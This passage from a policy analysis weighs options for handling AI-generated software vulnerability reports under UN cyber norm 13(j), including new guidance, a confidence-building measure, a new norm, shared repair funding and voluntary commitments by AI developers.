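Two thematic groups, one on specific challenges and the other on capacity building, are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026. Critical infrastructure and ransomware had the most support as topics in July. South Africa and Malawi asked for norms (f), (g) and (h), which concern critical infrastructure, and several states wanted to discuss AI. Three states raised disclosure, but none asked for a separate session on it, so if it comes up at all, it will most likely be in a discussion of AI or hospitals.

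The Netherlands suggested that the groups work through fictional scenarios, which would be a good way to introduce the subject. For example, an AI developer might report 300 flaws in software that hospitals use in forty countries, when the vendor can repair ten a week. Delegates would have to decide whom to tell first, who pays for the repairs, and what each government tells its hospitals during the 30 weeks the repairs take.

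The people who know most about such cases may be absent from the discussions. A youth organisation told the session that states had objected, without giving reasons, to more than 60 outside participants, including universities and technical bodies.

### How the options compare

States could leave the norm as it is, explain it further, base a confidence-building measure on it or write a new norm. They could also pay for repairs, and AI developers could make their own commitments. The table compares how each option would likely affect the main failures.

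| Option | Repairs fall behind reports | Embargoes fail early | Remedies don't reach users | Nobody can count retained flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| New guidance on norm 13(j) | Small, by discouraging unchecked reports | Small, by setting expectations about timing | Some | Some, if states publish figures |
| Confidence-building measure | None | Small, through faster warnings | Some, between governments | None |
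| New norm | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | A limit on paper that is hard to verify |
| Shared funding for repair | Large | Some, by shortening the wait for a fix | Some, if it also pays for installation | None |
| Commitments by AI developers | Large, if they pay for repair | Some | Small | Covers only the flaws that companies hold |

### Leaving the norm as it is

The case for leaving the norm unchanged is stronger than the first row suggests. Brazil noted that the 2015 norms are still relevant because they describe actions rather than particular technologies. Switzerland likewise sees no need for new norms or special confidence-building measures for AI. The words "encourage responsible reporting" apply equally to reports from AI systems and people, and changing them would not itself fix any software flaws.

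But the gaps in the text on deadlines, retention and repair would remain. Governments that want to concentrate on implementation still have to decide what the norm requires. Without more detail, a state can claim to meet the norm by publishing a policy and an e-mail address.

### New guidance on the existing norm

States could add to the 2021 guidance without renegotiating the norm. They could agree, for instance, that responsible reporting means checking a finding first and asking the maintainer how many reports the project can handle. They could also agree that a state with an equities process should publish how many flaws it keeps secret, and that helping to create a remedy counts towards meeting the norm. The checklist is an obvious place for these additions, since both the EU and South Korea want to treat it as a living document.

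The main obstacle is that the Global Mechanism works by consensus, so one government can block a sentence about retention. Israel, Iran and Russia have had reservations about the checklist. Colombia has invited states to publish their own interpretations of particular norms, which they can do without consensus. Regional groups can also act before the Global Mechanism does. South-East Asian states already have their own checklist, and the African Union is finishing its guidelines. The Geneva Manual, a guide from a dialogue that Switzerland set up, already covers vulnerability reporting.

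Guidance would give outsiders a definite standard to judge states by, which they lack now. It has no legal force, and the governments with the most to hide are the least likely to follow it. Still, it seems the most worthwhile of the diplomatic options, and a few willing states could start next month.

### A confidence-building measure

A measure based on norm 13(j) could have each state name a contact for vulnerability reports, test that contact regularly, and warn other states when an important remedy is available. The UN already has a directory of national contacts that states could use for this.

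The objections raised in 2025 have reasonable answers. This norm differs from most others because it involves states passing information to each other, which is largely what confidence-building measures are for. If states haven't discussed the idea properly, they can do so now. The EU prefers to put existing measures into practice early, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. Testing the contact directory with a mock vulnerability report would do that without adding a measure to the list.

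The greater danger is that governments would use the channel to share details of unfixed flaws, which intelligence agencies could exploit. The measure should cover remedies and contact details, and leave unfixed flaws to maintainers and the coordinators they choose.

### A new norm

Supporters of new rules argue that voluntary norms have not worked. Cuba pointed to the yearly rise in attacks and called for a binding instrument with permanent monitoring. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is binding and Russia breaches it anyway. Kiribati objected that it has too few delegates and experts for an open-ended renegotiation while the threats continue. It suggested considering new norms, based on experience, at the forum's review conference, which takes place every five years.

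China's proposal on AI would not fill the gaps in norm 13(j), because it deals with controlling models rather than reporting or repairing the flaws they find. A norm written for the purpose might say that states should not keep secret any flaw that a freely downloadable model can find. This is a good rule, but outsiders couldn't verify compliance, and the governments that benefit from secret flaws would have to agree to it. A norm against collecting reports of unexploited flaws would conflict directly with Chinese law. Negotiating either norm could take years and produce weaker wording than states have today.

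### Shared funding for repair

Paying for repairs is the only government option that directly addresses the backlog. Handling Anthropic's open-source reports would cost an estimated $7 million to $35 million a year, or $350,000 to $1.75 million each if twenty governments split it. Other finders' reports would add to the cost, but even several times as much would be a small part of a national cybersecurity budget.

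The UN is unlikely to raise the money. African states want a voluntary UN fund for cybersecurity capacity, but it would mainly train and equip governments, not pay maintainers. States postponed a decision on that fund in 2025. The United States opposed any new UN mechanisms for capacity building, citing the UN's financial crisis. A group of willing governments could set up a separate fund without wider agreement.

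Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to repair software from which large companies profit. Companies could match the public money, but waiting for all of them to agree would leave the flaws unfixed. Maintainers may worry that a government paying for repairs will ask for influence over the code or early access to vulnerability reports. An independent foundation should therefore choose the projects, and its contracts should forbid it from sharing details of unfixed flaws with its funders. The fund should start with projects that already have someone willing to work more hours.

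### Commitments by AI developers

UN norms apply to states, but a handful of companies decide how many AI-generated reports some projects receive. Türkiye suggested that the Global Mechanism consider voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying powerful models, with "responsible access" to the most sensitive capabilities. Developers could act sooner by promising to have a person check each finding unless the maintainer prefers raw results, supply a tested patch, publish the age of their reports of unfixed flaws, and keep those reports away from agencies that might exploit the flaws.

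Developers could also pay maintainers for the work their reports create. The $7 million estimate comes to about $900 per report, less than OpenAI spent per flaw in its Linux search, so a developer that can afford to search can usually afford to pay maintainers too. If maintainers were paid for each report they assessed, whether or not the flaw was real, this would also discourage searches that mainly produce minor bugs.

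Such promises would bind only the companies that made them, and anyone can search for flaws with a downloadable model. But the largest developers send thousands of reports, and other finders may copy their practices.

France and the United Kingdom's Pall Mall process, which deals with the market in hacking tools, is a precedent for working outside the UN. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025 and began negotiating guidelines for the industry in July 2026. Brazil objects that groups of like-minded countries talk in "echo chambers", which limits their reach and legitimacy. That is a fair criticism of rules meant for every state, but it has less force against a company's promise to check its own reports and pay for the repairs, which would impose nothing on Brazil and give Brazilian users the fixes too.
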